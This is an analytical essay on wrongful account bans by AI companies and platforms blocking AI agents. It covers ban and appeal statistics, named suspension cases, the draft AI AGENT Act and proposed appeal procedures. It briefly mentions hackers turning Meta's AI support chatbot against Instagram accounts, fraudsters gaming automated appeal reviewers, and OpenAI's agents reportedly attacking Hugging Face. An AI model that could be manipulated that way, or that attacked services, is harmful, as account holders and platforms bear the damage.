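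McCarty would rather have a few false positives than a lot of false negatives. That is reasonable for a package that may be stealing passwords, especially if the developer can get it restored the same day. But even fast blocking can include some checking. In November 2025, Amazon's researchers found thousands of suspicious packages linked to a scheme that paid developers in cryptocurrency. AWS says they investigated the pattern and checked their results before asking OpenSSF, the foundation that runs the shared collection of malware reports, to review the findings. Because people had already checked the general pattern, the researchers could submit the packages in bulk without holding each one for a separate investigation, and each received a malware identifier within 30 minutes.

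Publishing an accusation requires more evidence than stopping a download. A marketplace can pause an agent tool on a single strong flag and restore it within a minute of finding a mistake. But if it reports the tool to a shared database as malware, other companies may copy the verdict and miss the correction. The marketplace should have a person examine the tool before reporting it, or label the entry as unconfirmed and give it an expiry date. If the tool is actively stealing data, the marketplace can warn others at once, but it should state what it has seen the tool do so they can check.

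## Wrongful suspensions by AI companies

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period it reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. OpenAI and Google publish no comparable totals, so outsiders learn of their mistaken bans mainly from customers who complain in public.

### What the companies publish

The table compares the latest figures with those that Anthropic published for the previous six months.

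| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but reversals grew 25-fold. The overturn rate was also low in late 2024, at 4.2%, calculated from the totals in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. A single faulty detector could also be responsible. At the earlier 3.3% rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans, so a detector that caused 29,000 additional successful appeals would explain the whole increase in the overturn rate.

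Anthropic doesn't break down its ban totals by reason, so they don't show how many bans involved harm. Its help page lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms and signing up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, and someone banned only for their location may have harmed nobody. The totals also combine all of Anthropic's products, so they don't show how many agent providers lost access to their model.

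Anthropic also does not publish how long an appeal takes, though it warns on its help page that replies are slower than normal. It received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, Anthropic would need about 46 people reviewing appeals eight hours a day, seven days a week. If even 1% of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong, that would be 110,000 accounts, well over twice the number restored.

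Anthropic warns businesses that use its interface when bad behaviour across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. If a threshold is a count rather than a rate, a travel agent with 40,000 users could reach it while a smaller competitor with the same share of card thieves among its users would not.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content user data and 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months, but gives no figures for bans or appeals. Its separate EU report covers account restrictions, but the suspension count includes warnings, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so it doesn't show how many people lost access. More detail may follow. DW reported that the EU has since placed ChatGPT under its rules for very large services, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says those rules require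 fuller disclosure.

*Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page from No AI Lockout, lists no Google figures on AI accounts. But it quotes Google's November 2025 announcement that the company had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by over 80% and resolved 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Google can evidently measure incorrect suspensions for some customers.

Anthropic's overturn rate is low compared with those of large online platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that these platforms reversed 39.1% of the EU complaints they decided in the second half of 2025 and for which they disclosed the outcome. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. But most of those complaints probably concerned posts and product listings, and an AI company that bans networks of fake accounts may have fewer honest people appealing.

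### OpenClaw, February to April

In February 2026, some subscribers to Google's AI plans, including the $250-a-month Ultra plan, lost access to Antigravity after connecting it to OpenClaw. They had given OpenClaw their Antigravity token so the agent could run on a flat-rate subscription. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they received no warning emails. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said the company had blocked accounts whose traffic came mostly from outside Antigravity, in many cases over 90% of it.

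Customers had trouble finding anyone who could help. In *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one subscriber says Google Cloud support sent them to subscription support, which sent them back. Another posted a chat in which a Google support agent confirmed he could use OpenClaw with his Ultra plan. Nobody outside Google can verify these accounts, but if the chat is genuine, a support agent had approved the same use that led Google to cut off other subscribers.

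Mohan had first suggested that only "eligible" users would return, but on 27 February Google reinstated everyone. It kept the rule, added OpenClaw by name to its list of prohibited tools, and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future.

Anthropic suspended OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, on 10 April, citing "suspicious activity". *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that he posted the notice on X and regained access within hours, after the post spread. The week before, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw on flat-rate plans, and Steinberger suggested that the timing was no coincidence. Anthropic attributed the suspension to automated systems and denied that it was a permanent action against him or OpenClaw. The quick reversal fits that explanation, but the company never said what had looked suspicious.

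*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on a technology forum that month, describes a harder time for a less famous customer, a company working in agriculture. The poster, who worked there, said Anthropic had banned the whole organisation, including its administrators' email addresses, so they could no longer see usage or billing. The poster wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had raised an alarm, and had contacted Anthropic through several channels without getting a reply. The customer's post is the only evidence for this account.

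### OpenAI's bans for "cyber abuse"

At the end of June, several ChatGPT subscribers complained on forums that OpenAI had closed their accounts. One of them wrote a week later that OpenAI had apologised for a wrongful ban and restored the account, but on the free plan, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026).

Clearer evidence comes from the autumn, when OpenAI began accusing some users of Codex, its coding agent, of "cyber abuse". Several had been reverse engineering, which means taking a program or device apart to learn how it works. Hackers do this to find a way to break in, but owners may do it to see what data their television sends to its manufacturer.

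A security researcher known as log4j was in the second group, by his own account. *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) reports that he had found his Samsung television using AI to record audio and screenshots for advertisers. On 23 October he announced that OpenAI had closed his account, which held about $500. He said he had examined only his own devices and had never used Codex to find or exploit security holes.

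VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) quotes the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni, who wrote three days after the ban that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering. But OpenAI did not restore log4j's account until 3 November, 11 days after the ban, when it apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese technology report, notes that the apology email did not mention reverse engineering or say whether any policy had changed.

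Other complaints suggest that the detector reacted to more than reverse engineering. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes using Codex only for ordinary web pages. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes building a tool to export customer records from the developer's own system. Software that copies a whole table of accounts looks a little like data theft, though it isn't theft if the developer owns the table. OpenAI has not confirmed either mistake or said how many people it wrongly accused.

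A larger wave of complaints began on 7 November. Some customers reported that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts without notice, including one who belonged to its access programme for security specialists and signed in with a physical key. OpenAI told another customer that their account was linked to a previously banned one. The customer denied having any other account and lost an appeal in about an hour. Another, who had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, wrote that OpenAI had rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute.

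That last complaint is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's EU report for 2024, which said that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. A person can reject a hopeless appeal in a minute, but would struggle to read a detailed one, check the account and reply in that time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision.

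By 8 November, OpenAI had not explained the deactivations or said how many there were. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, lists possible explanations. OpenAI may have been targeting people who resold free credits, shared accounts or extracted its models' output to train rival models. It had also just limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, and a new usage policy was due on 20 November. None of this is confirmed, and it would be a mistake to count all the deactivations as wrongful, because resellers have a strong incentive to claim innocence.

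### Google's mistake in November

On 28 November a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. According to *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026), the notice said the account appeared to belong to a group used to break Google's policies, possibly by a bot. Antigravity had asked Noah to prove his identity, and he said the ban came while he was trying to do so. Millions of people saw the post. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind told another worried developer that Google would fix the problem, and Noah had his account back within a day.

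Google said Noah had left the account idle for a long time and then activated a free trial that somebody had given him. Its software wrongly flagged this as a hijacking. The company said the suspension was unrelated to how he used its AI.

On 1 December Google rewrote Antigravity's terms. Customers who violate them now lose access only to Antigravity, not to the rest of their Google account, and can appeal. The new terms also let other programs run an unmodified copy of Antigravity, but still forbid the kind of token sharing that led to the February restrictions.

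The new terms would not have helped Noah, because he had not violated the old ones. The software that locked him out protects accounts from thieves, and Google can still lock a whole account for that reason. Google also promised to let more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message, which is more useful here. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would let people resolve such problems "in seconds".

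### Which cases were mistakes

The two companies involved admitted error in only two of the named cases. The table separates those two from breaches of the terms, payment problems and unexplained cases.

| Case | Reason given to the customer | Time until access returned | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenClaw users, February | Policy violation | By about 27 February | Breach of terms, though some users say the rule was unclear | Google's statements and users' accounts |
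| Anthropic and Steinberger, April | "Suspicious activity" | Hours | Probably a detector's error | Anthropic blamed automated systems |
| Anthropic and the agricultural company, April | None | Unknown | Unexplained | Customer's account only |
| OpenAI and a subscriber, June | Unknown | About a week, on a lower plan | Error, cause unknown | Customer's account only |
| OpenAI and log4j, October | "Cyber abuse" | 11 days | Detector's error | OpenAI's apology |
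| OpenAI deactivations, November | None, or a linked account | Unknown | Unexplained, possibly mixed | Customers' accounts only |
| Google and Noah, November | Linked accounts, possible bot | Under a day | Detector's error | Google's admission |
| Google and Andersen, November | Unknown | Unknown | Payment freeze | Customer's account only |

These customers could do little with a stated reason unless it identified the conduct. The reason "cyber abuse" did not show log4j which of his requests had caused the suspension, so he could only deny everything. Noah's notice was more specific, but it cited something he had not done and left out the trial and the idle months, which he could have explained.

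### The effect of publicity

Steinberger and Noah both got their accounts back within a day of posts that spread widely. The agricultural company and the four-year subscriber said they received only automatic replies or none at all. Sharma points out that Noah could contact someone at Google DeepMind directly, while most people have only the appeal form.

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in six months show that companies don't correct only the mistakes that embarrass them, since very few of those customers can have been famous. Publicity probably speeds up a customer's review by bringing the case to somebody with the power to decide it. We can't measure how much faster it is until the companies publish the typical wait for an ordinary appeal. Fame also affects which cases outsiders hear about, because a customer who quietly gets an account back in two hours has little reason to post about it.

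Even a famous customer may have to wait for a resolution. The dispute over log4j was public from the first day, and an OpenAI engineer had effectively conceded the point by the fourth day.

### Losing more than the agent

The Google cases caused so much alarm because one account controls many services. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, and this led to his YouTube channel being removed from the programme that pays creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, though many people who repeated the story assumed he had. In February, Mohan insisted that Google cut off only Antigravity, but one user posted an email stating that Google had disabled his entire account, and others reported losing a second coding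 tool.

A suspension needs more evidence if it also cuts the customer off from other services. Suppose closing an account would prevent $1,000 of abuse if the suspicion is right. If a mistaken closure takes away only a coding tool, worth $50 to the customer until the review, closing the account breaks even when the suspicion is about 5% likely to be right. If it also takes away email, photographs and advertising income worth $5,000, that probability rises to about 83%. A company that can switch off a single service can therefore act much sooner.

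Some developers responded by recommending a separate Google account for trying Gemini, but this could backfire. Noah's account was a secondary one, and Google's software flagged it because it suddenly started a trial after sitting idle for a long time. A customer who uses a spare account as a precaution may therefore look more like a fraudster than one who uses their only account.

When users suspended by OpenAI or Anthropic lose more than access, they usually lose stored work. ChatGPT customers described losing notes, diaries and half-finished projects, and OpenAI's ordinary data export is available only to users who are logged in. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may limit the export depending on the violation. Allowing exports costs the company little and makes a mistaken ban much less harmful.

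### Why they act without warning

Google gave two different reasons for acting first. In February, it cited the load on its service. That load justified a quick response, but slowing the heaviest accounts, as one user on the forum suggested, would also have protected other customers.

In November, Google cited theft as the reason and compared its software to a bank's checks for fraudulent access. This is a better argument, because a thief who controls an account also sees its warnings and might empty it before the owner could respond. It supports locking the account immediately and then checking the owner's identity, but not keeping the owner locked out once the check is complete.

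Google now says it normally warns users about policy violations before disabling a service. In its 2024 report, OpenAI also described automated warnings, with termination for repeated violations. It reserved the right to terminate immediately for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material.

Suspected hacking is a harder case, because a model can help an attacker do a lot of damage before anyone reads a warning. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted by VPNLab.io, thinks AI companies make their filters too strict because they are under pressure not to assist criminals. A strict filter may be right for the first hour. If an attacker would do $50,000 of damage before a review and a mistaken suspension would cost a researcher $1,000, a 2% chance that the user is an attacker is enough to justify cutting off access. But log4j had published his work on the television two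 days before the ban, and a reviewer could have read it the same afternoon.

### Complaints on Reddit

Individual cases can't show how widespread the problem is. The nearest thing to a broad survey is *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), a study by Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a Gemini model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then grouped the complaints without using an existing list of harms.

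The researchers' analysis produced 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, including one for wrongful bans and loss of access and another for the absence of human help or an appeal. The researchers note that some other topics came up too rarely to be included, so these complaints were at least common enough to form their own subdivisions.

The filter's errors make a precise count difficult. In a check of 100 posts, only 35 of the 50 that the model had selected were about harm from AI, and one of the 50 it had rejected should have been included. The study reports that the filter finds 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies to the balanced sample, and the full collection contains far more rejected posts than selected ones. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts were a mistake, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of the total.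 That estimate is weak because it relies on a single post, but it shows how uncertain the 97% is.

The undercount is probably worse for wrongful suspensions, because the researchers told the model to leave out posts that contained only general complaints about account access. Someone who wrote "they closed my account and nobody answers" might not be counted. Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the public, and the data end before the autumn bans. The researchers did not try to establish whether the bans were wrong, which would have required the companies' records.

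## How an appeal should work

When a platform wrongly cuts off a provider, the provider needs somebody to review the evidence while it still has customers. The fullest American proposal for such a review is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Warner. It would give people the right to send an agent of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. A platform could still refuse an agent for security reasons, but the agent's provider could appeal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

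Warner published a draft in June and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no co-sponsors. The introduced version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), has 25 pages, like the draft. It keeps the reports to the FTC and the review of refusals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In July the bill was in the Senate commerce committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

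### The steps in the draft act

Under the June draft, a platform would set privacy and security standards for agents and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. The standards could be no stricter than reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or its users' data. Each agent provider would have to register with the FTC, which could let providers vouch for themselves. The FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A thief could register and operate for months before anyone checked, which is a good reason to let platforms refuse agents on their own authority.

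A platform that refused an agent under its standards would have to report its grounds to the FTC and explain to the provider how the agent had fallen short. The provider would get a 14-day cure period to meet the standards, though the draft puts that number in brackets, which usually means it is still undecided. The platform could keep the agent out during the cure period until the provider showed that it complied. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or "not supported by the information submitted" by the platform.

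This is much more than the model companies' contracts promise. A platform could not make up a rule after the fact, it would always have to give the provider reasons, and someone outside the platform could overrule it. The FTC would also publish the platform's reports, with personal and sensitive business details removed, so outsiders could see whether a platform kept refusing access to its rivals.

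However, the act would leave out many of the most important cut-offs. It covers agents that visit a platform on a user's behalf, so a travel agent that lost access to its model would still have only its contract to rely on. Few airlines would reach the threshold of 50 million monthly customers unless their frequent-flyer members count. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the act has agents enter through a separate interface and does not address agents that control the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet.

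### A false accusation under the draft

Suppose a large travel site refuses the booking agent because the site's software wrongly concludes that the agent charges stolen cards. The provider has nothing to cure, but it could still use the cure period to show that it already meets the standards, perhaps by sending the cardholders' approvals on the first day. However, the travel site would decide whether that was good enough, and the draft has no provision for what happens when the 14 days run out.

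The provider could then appeal, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide, gives no right to access in the meantime and offers no compensation. If the refusal costs $20,000 a day, the provider could lose $280,000 during the cure period alone. The FTC could fine a platform that broke the act and count every affected user as a separate violation. A fine for shutting out 40,000 users might therefore be very large, but none of it would go to the provider.

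The test on appeal is also poorly suited to correcting factual mistakes. American courts use the words "arbitrary" and "capricious" when they review government agencies, and they normally defer to an agency that considered the important evidence. But a platform would not have to ask for the provider's evidence before refusing its agent. If the travel site reported that its detector had flagged 12 purchases, the report might well support the refusal, even though the provider's records would show that all 12 were honest. The FTC could find that ignoring those records was arbitrary, but the draft does not require the FTC to look at them.

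A separate clause is worse for an honest provider. It lets a platform skip the notice, cure period and appeal when it revokes access for an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a plain-language summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the clause as covering agents that repeatedly *conduct* such activity. The difference matters because a booking agent with a dozen card thieves among its 40,000 users arguably facilitates fraud but does not conduct it. Its provider could file a general complaint with the FTC, again without a deadline.

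Congress could easily close these gaps by giving the FTC five days to decide whether an agent should have access during the appeal, telling it to consider the provider's records, and extending the same appeal to revocations for fraud. A harder problem is that the system depends on technical standards that do not exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests this is probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

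### Certifying agents in advance

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certified delegation, in which auditors would check an agent before anyone accuses it. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was software, but could refuse an uncertified one. Certification would require reliable logs, so an honest provider would already have much of the evidence it needed for an appeal.

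The paper's main argument is that the threat of exclusion discourages investment. If a provider spends $1 million adapting its agent to one marketplace, the marketplace can threaten to shut it out and demand most of the profit. A provider that expects this will spend less. Giving users an unconditional right to send any agent would reduce the problem, but providers would spend too little on safety because other people would bear part of the harm.

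In the model, an agent's expected harm K falls as its provider invests an amount i:

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i).

Here ρ₀ is the harm with no investment and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. The agent earns protected access if K(i) is no higher than a published limit, K̄. The provider therefore has to invest at least

i = (ρ₀/K̄ − 1) / ρ₁.

The minimum investment is 1.96 when ρ₀ is 0.15, ρ₁ is 2 and the limit is 0.0305. Zhang and Xu compared this arrangement with two simpler ones and the theoretical best.

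| | Platform decides | User decides | Certified delegation | Theoretical best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| Share of possible welfare lost | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% | 0% |

Zhang and Xu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. Certified delegation beat both alternatives only when the limit was between 0.022 and 0.047, because providers would not bother to qualify under a much stricter one. Even the best limit required more investment than a provider would choose for itself, so somebody might have to subsidise that investment.

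The simulation is also weaker evidence about safety than it looks. It uses one number for both the provider's safety work and its agent's skill, so better logging automatically makes the agent better at its job. In a scenario loosely modelled on Amazon and Perplexity, more productive investment was worth $3.73 billion a year, while lower risk was worth only $0.05 billion. The published harm figures also do not match the formula. An investment of 1.96 should leave harm of 0.0305, but the results list 0.020. Certified delegation came out ahead in 13 of 14 variations, though according to a note left in the paper, the list of variations may still need correcting to match the code.

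The simulated platform never suspends anyone by mistake, so the results don't show how an appeal should work. Zhang and Xu address this in their policy discussion, where they accept that certifiers will sometimes reject good agents and pass bad ones. They would let a platform suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and on logged technical reasons. A provider that disputed the danger would get notice, a cure period and an appeal. They do not propose any deadlines.

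Certification can change the starting odds that an agent is harmful, though it can't show whether a particular purchase was honest. If only one certified agent in 10,000 were harmful, about 99% of the hypothetical detector's flags on certified agents would be wrong, so a platform should require more than one flag before suspending a certified agent.

### What to put in the notice

A notice about the forty tickets should give the rule, the time of the suspicious purchase, and the booking references, which the provider can use to look up what the traveller asked for. It should also name a reviewer and set a deadline for replying.

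A thief can already guess what the software looks for by comparing his purchases that fail with those that go through. He would learn something new from the notice's list only if it included purchases that the airline has let through and is still watching. The airline could leave those out for a day or two.

A platform should send the notice to contact details that are older than the suspicious activity. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If hackers have changed an account's email address, a notice sent there will reach them instead of the owner.

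One banned user asked, in a public comment to the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta created to review its decisions, that every user be shown the specific content and times, along with any earlier violations, before a permanent ban. That is reasonable for termination, when the platform has had time to put a file together. In an emergency, compiling all of this would delay the notice, and a short list sent immediately is more useful to an honest provider than a full file a week later.

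### Evidence the provider cannot see

Some evidence has to stay secret even during an appeal, such as a bank's report that names fraud victims. Courts face the same problem with secret intelligence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its American wind farms. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer can challenge secret evidence on behalf of a suspect who isn't allowed to see it. The House of Lords held in *AF* (2009) that a suspect under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts, had to be told enough about the allegations to give that lawyer useful instructions.

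A platform could do something similar by giving the provider a summary and showing the reviewer everything. The provider might learn that "two banks reported 12 purchases between 08:10 and 08:50", but not the victims' names. But the reviewer would hear only one side's account of the withheld evidence, like the judges in the No-IP and mooo.com cases. An independent specialist could test that evidence, but might charge several thousand dollars. That is worth paying before terminating a business's access, but not before extending a suspension by a day.

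Secret evidence should therefore be enough to suspend access for the first few days, but not enough by itself to terminate it. This rule would occasionally protect a real criminal identified only by a confidential source. In such a case, the platform could give its evidence to the police or ask a court for an order.

### Who should decide

The platform's own staff can usually decide fastest because they know the systems and already have the logs, but they work for a company that may compete with the agent. A government agency has no such conflict of interest but would struggle to keep up with new techniques. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision when the platform is a competitor. They would let platforms do the checking for low-risk uses where the platform has little to gain from excluding the agent.

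An outside body can uphold a ban and still criticise how a company disables accounts in general. The Oversight Board did this with its first ruling on a disabled account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026. According to Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans*, an Instagram user had threatened a woman journalist and posted pictures of her with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the permanent ban, but in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* it objected to a lack of transparency and consistency in Meta's "two-system" approach, which includes what it called "one and done" bans.

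The Board drew on more than 750 public comments, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Consulting that widely is a good way to examine a company's rules, but too slow for deciding whether a business can open tomorrow. The case also did not test how the Board would handle a false accusation, because anyone could read the threats. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes another account case, which the Board announced on 2 December. It concerns an Instagram profile with a picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name, so the main dispute is again probably about the penalty and not the facts.

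The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies handle individual cases, but platforms can ignore their rulings, as Google did in the disputes over its app store. The bodies are also slow. They normally have up to 90 days to decide, or 180 for very complex disputes. The Google cases took a median of 86 days, which is within the normal limit, but a developer with no other income would have gone almost three months without sales.

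A sensible compromise is to let the platform's staff review a suspension on the first day, as long as the reviewer was not the person who ordered it. If the suspension lasts more than about ten days, an outsider whose decision binds the platform should take over, or sooner if the platform sells a competing agent.

### Human and automated reviewers

In March 2026, Meta said it would let AI judge more accounts and handle the appeals too. That month, according to Constantin, Meta accused Camille Hanson of fraud and deception. Hanson taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta refused her appeal after a week and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

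Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. Even if the 13% figure is right, it doesn't measure how well the tools find mistakes in an earlier decision, which is what an appeal requires. Software that relies on the same signals as the detector will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. A person who makes slightly more mistakes overall may correct more wrongful bans by asking for a document the detector didn't have.

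Banning software from appeals would be a mistake, though. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, and a model can compare thousands of log entries with a bank's records in seconds. One solution is to let software grant an appeal but allow only a person to refuse one. That would save staff time on the obvious mistakes, and a person would review every appeal the software didn't grant.

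Fraudsters would then try to write appeals that the software accepts. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A platform should therefore let software restore only limited access, so that a fraudster whose appeal succeeds gains little.

### Who has to prove what

The draft act puts the burden of proof on the provider from the start by requiring it to show that its agent meets the standards. The argument for this is that the provider has the records and knows how its agent works. But an honest provider can't prove that none of its 40,000 users is a thief, and the platform has no reason to investigate further if it wins whenever the evidence is unclear.

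Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. A platform could require each side to produce the evidence it holds, so the platform would produce its log of the suspicious purchases and the provider would produce its users' instructions and payment approvals. If the provider refused without a good reason, the reviewer could count that against it. After the first few days, the platform would have the duty to persuade, so if both sides had produced what they had and the answer was still unclear, the provider would get its access back. The platform would also need stronger evidence for each extension, because each further day of suspension usually prevents less harm.

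### Access during the appeal

American copyright law provides a way to restore removed material before anyone decides who is right. Under section 512(g) of the Copyright Act, a website that removes a user's video after a copyright complaint can protect itself from a claim by that user if it follows certain steps. It must promptly tell the user about the removal. She can then send a counter-notice that gives her name and address, accepts the authority of a federal court and states under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. The website must send this to the complainant and restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant tells it that he has sued her.

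The counter-notice works because the user can be punished for lying and the complainant has to pay for a lawsuit to keep the video down. The procedure would work less well for agents. Ten business days is a long time for a provider losing $20,000 a day, but automatically restoring a card thief's access could be much more expensive than putting back a copied video. Cardholders are also unlikely to sue over one charge, and the platform is often the complainant itself.

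A company can give an agent partial access, an option that the copyright rule leaves out. Suppose a harmful agent would steal $50,000 a day with full access, but only $1,000 if the airline capped its purchases and confirmed each new card with the bank. A harmless agent would lose $20,000 a day under a full suspension and $4,000 under those limits. The last column shows the average loss when the agent is 30% likely to be harmful.

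| Decision during the appeal | Daily loss if harmful | Daily loss if harmless | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full suspension | $0 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Restore access with limits | $1,000 | $4,000 | $3,100 |
| Restore full access | $50,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

With these figures, limited access is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of harm is between about 7.5% and 94%, so the airline can make a good decision without settling the main dispute. The method fails when a single action could do most of the damage. For example, an agent suspected of copying medical records should not be allowed to read another file until somebody has examined the evidence.

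The airline could still borrow the signed statement. An identified person at the provider would have to vouch for the provider's records before it got limited access, which would deter some thieves and make the others easier to pursue.

### Compensation and bonds

An American court that grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the winning side to post security. The other side can claim its losses from that money if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A platform could not post security for every suspension. If the hypothetical platform set aside $20,000 for each of the 10,940 agents its detector flagged, it would need almost $219 million.

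Requiring platforms to pay for every mistake would also make them too slow to stop thefts, as in the stolen-card example. A better rule would make them pay only for delay. If a platform had three days to review a suspension and had to pay a fixed $2,000 for each later day, a mistaken suspension that lasted two weeks would cost it $22,000. The platform could still act quickly on a reasonable suspicion without paying, as long as it didn't ignore the appeal. The payment would not cover the provider's whole loss, and a large platform might prefer paying to reviewing the appeal on time, so the daily amount would have to rise as the delay continued.

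Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents post bonds or buy insurance. A bond could also cover losses from mistakes made in the provider's favour. If limited access would let a thief take $1,000 a day for ten days, a $10,000 bond would cover the victims' losses. It would also remove the thief's profit, unless he posted it with stolen money. But a two-person start-up that has just lost its sales may not have $10,000, even though it needs the access most. Insurance bought in advance would cost the start-up less, and the insurer would have a reason to check the agent.

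### Too many appeals

Free, fast appeals will attract people with hopeless cases, and AI can write a thousand plausible appeals in an afternoon. A $50 deposit, refunded unless the appeal was plainly baseless, would force someone who filed 10,000 fake appeals to tie up $500,000. It would also deter some honest hobbyists. European law instead lets users take a case to an outside dispute body for little or no money, but requires platforms to warn people who frequently file plainly unfounded complaints and then stop handling their complaints for a time.

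Platforms can also decide similar appeals together. Suppose a new detection rule suspends 3,000 agents in a day and 300 providers appeal. Reviewing the appeals at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. The platform could instead pick 30 of the 3,000 agents at random and check them in ten hours. If 24 are harmless, the platform should switch off the rule and restore limited access to every agent that only this rule had flagged, including those whose providers never appealed. The sample has to come from all 3,000 agents, because honest providers are probably more likely to appeal.

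The platform still has to decide which of the remaining appeals to hear first. The commenter who wrote to the Oversight Board wanted priority for people who run large, long-standing groups. This would often protect the most users, but a small company may run out of money sooner than a large one. A platform could ask each provider how many days it can survive without access and demand proof from those that claim the fewest.

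### One suspension from start to finish

At 09:00 on a Monday, an airline's software detects that one booking agent has made 400 purchases in an hour, mostly on cards the airline has never seen. A bank reports that 12 of them were fraudulent. The airline suspects that the provider's card check has failed and that thieves can now use any stolen card. At 09:30 it stops all purchases by the agent, but still lets the agent's users check in and get refunds.

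The provider replies by 13:30. Its records show that 388 of the purchases came from a tour operator whose student trips had just gone on sale, and that the cardholders had approved them. The provider has already closed the accounts behind the other 12. A reviewer who had no part in the suspension restores limited access at 17:30. By Wednesday afternoon no bank has reported any more fraud, and the airline restores full access.

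The table separates the steps that have a precedent from those that are only illustrative. The precedents come from different laws, and none of them requires a private airline to follow this timetable.

| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:30 | The airline stops purchases before hearing from the provider | Precedent: *FDIC v. Mallen* and similar cases, for governments |
| Monday, 09:30 | It sends its reasons at the same time | Precedent: Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for hosts |
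| Monday, 13:30 | The provider sends its records and a signed statement | Precedent for the statement: copyright counter-notices. The four hours are an illustration |
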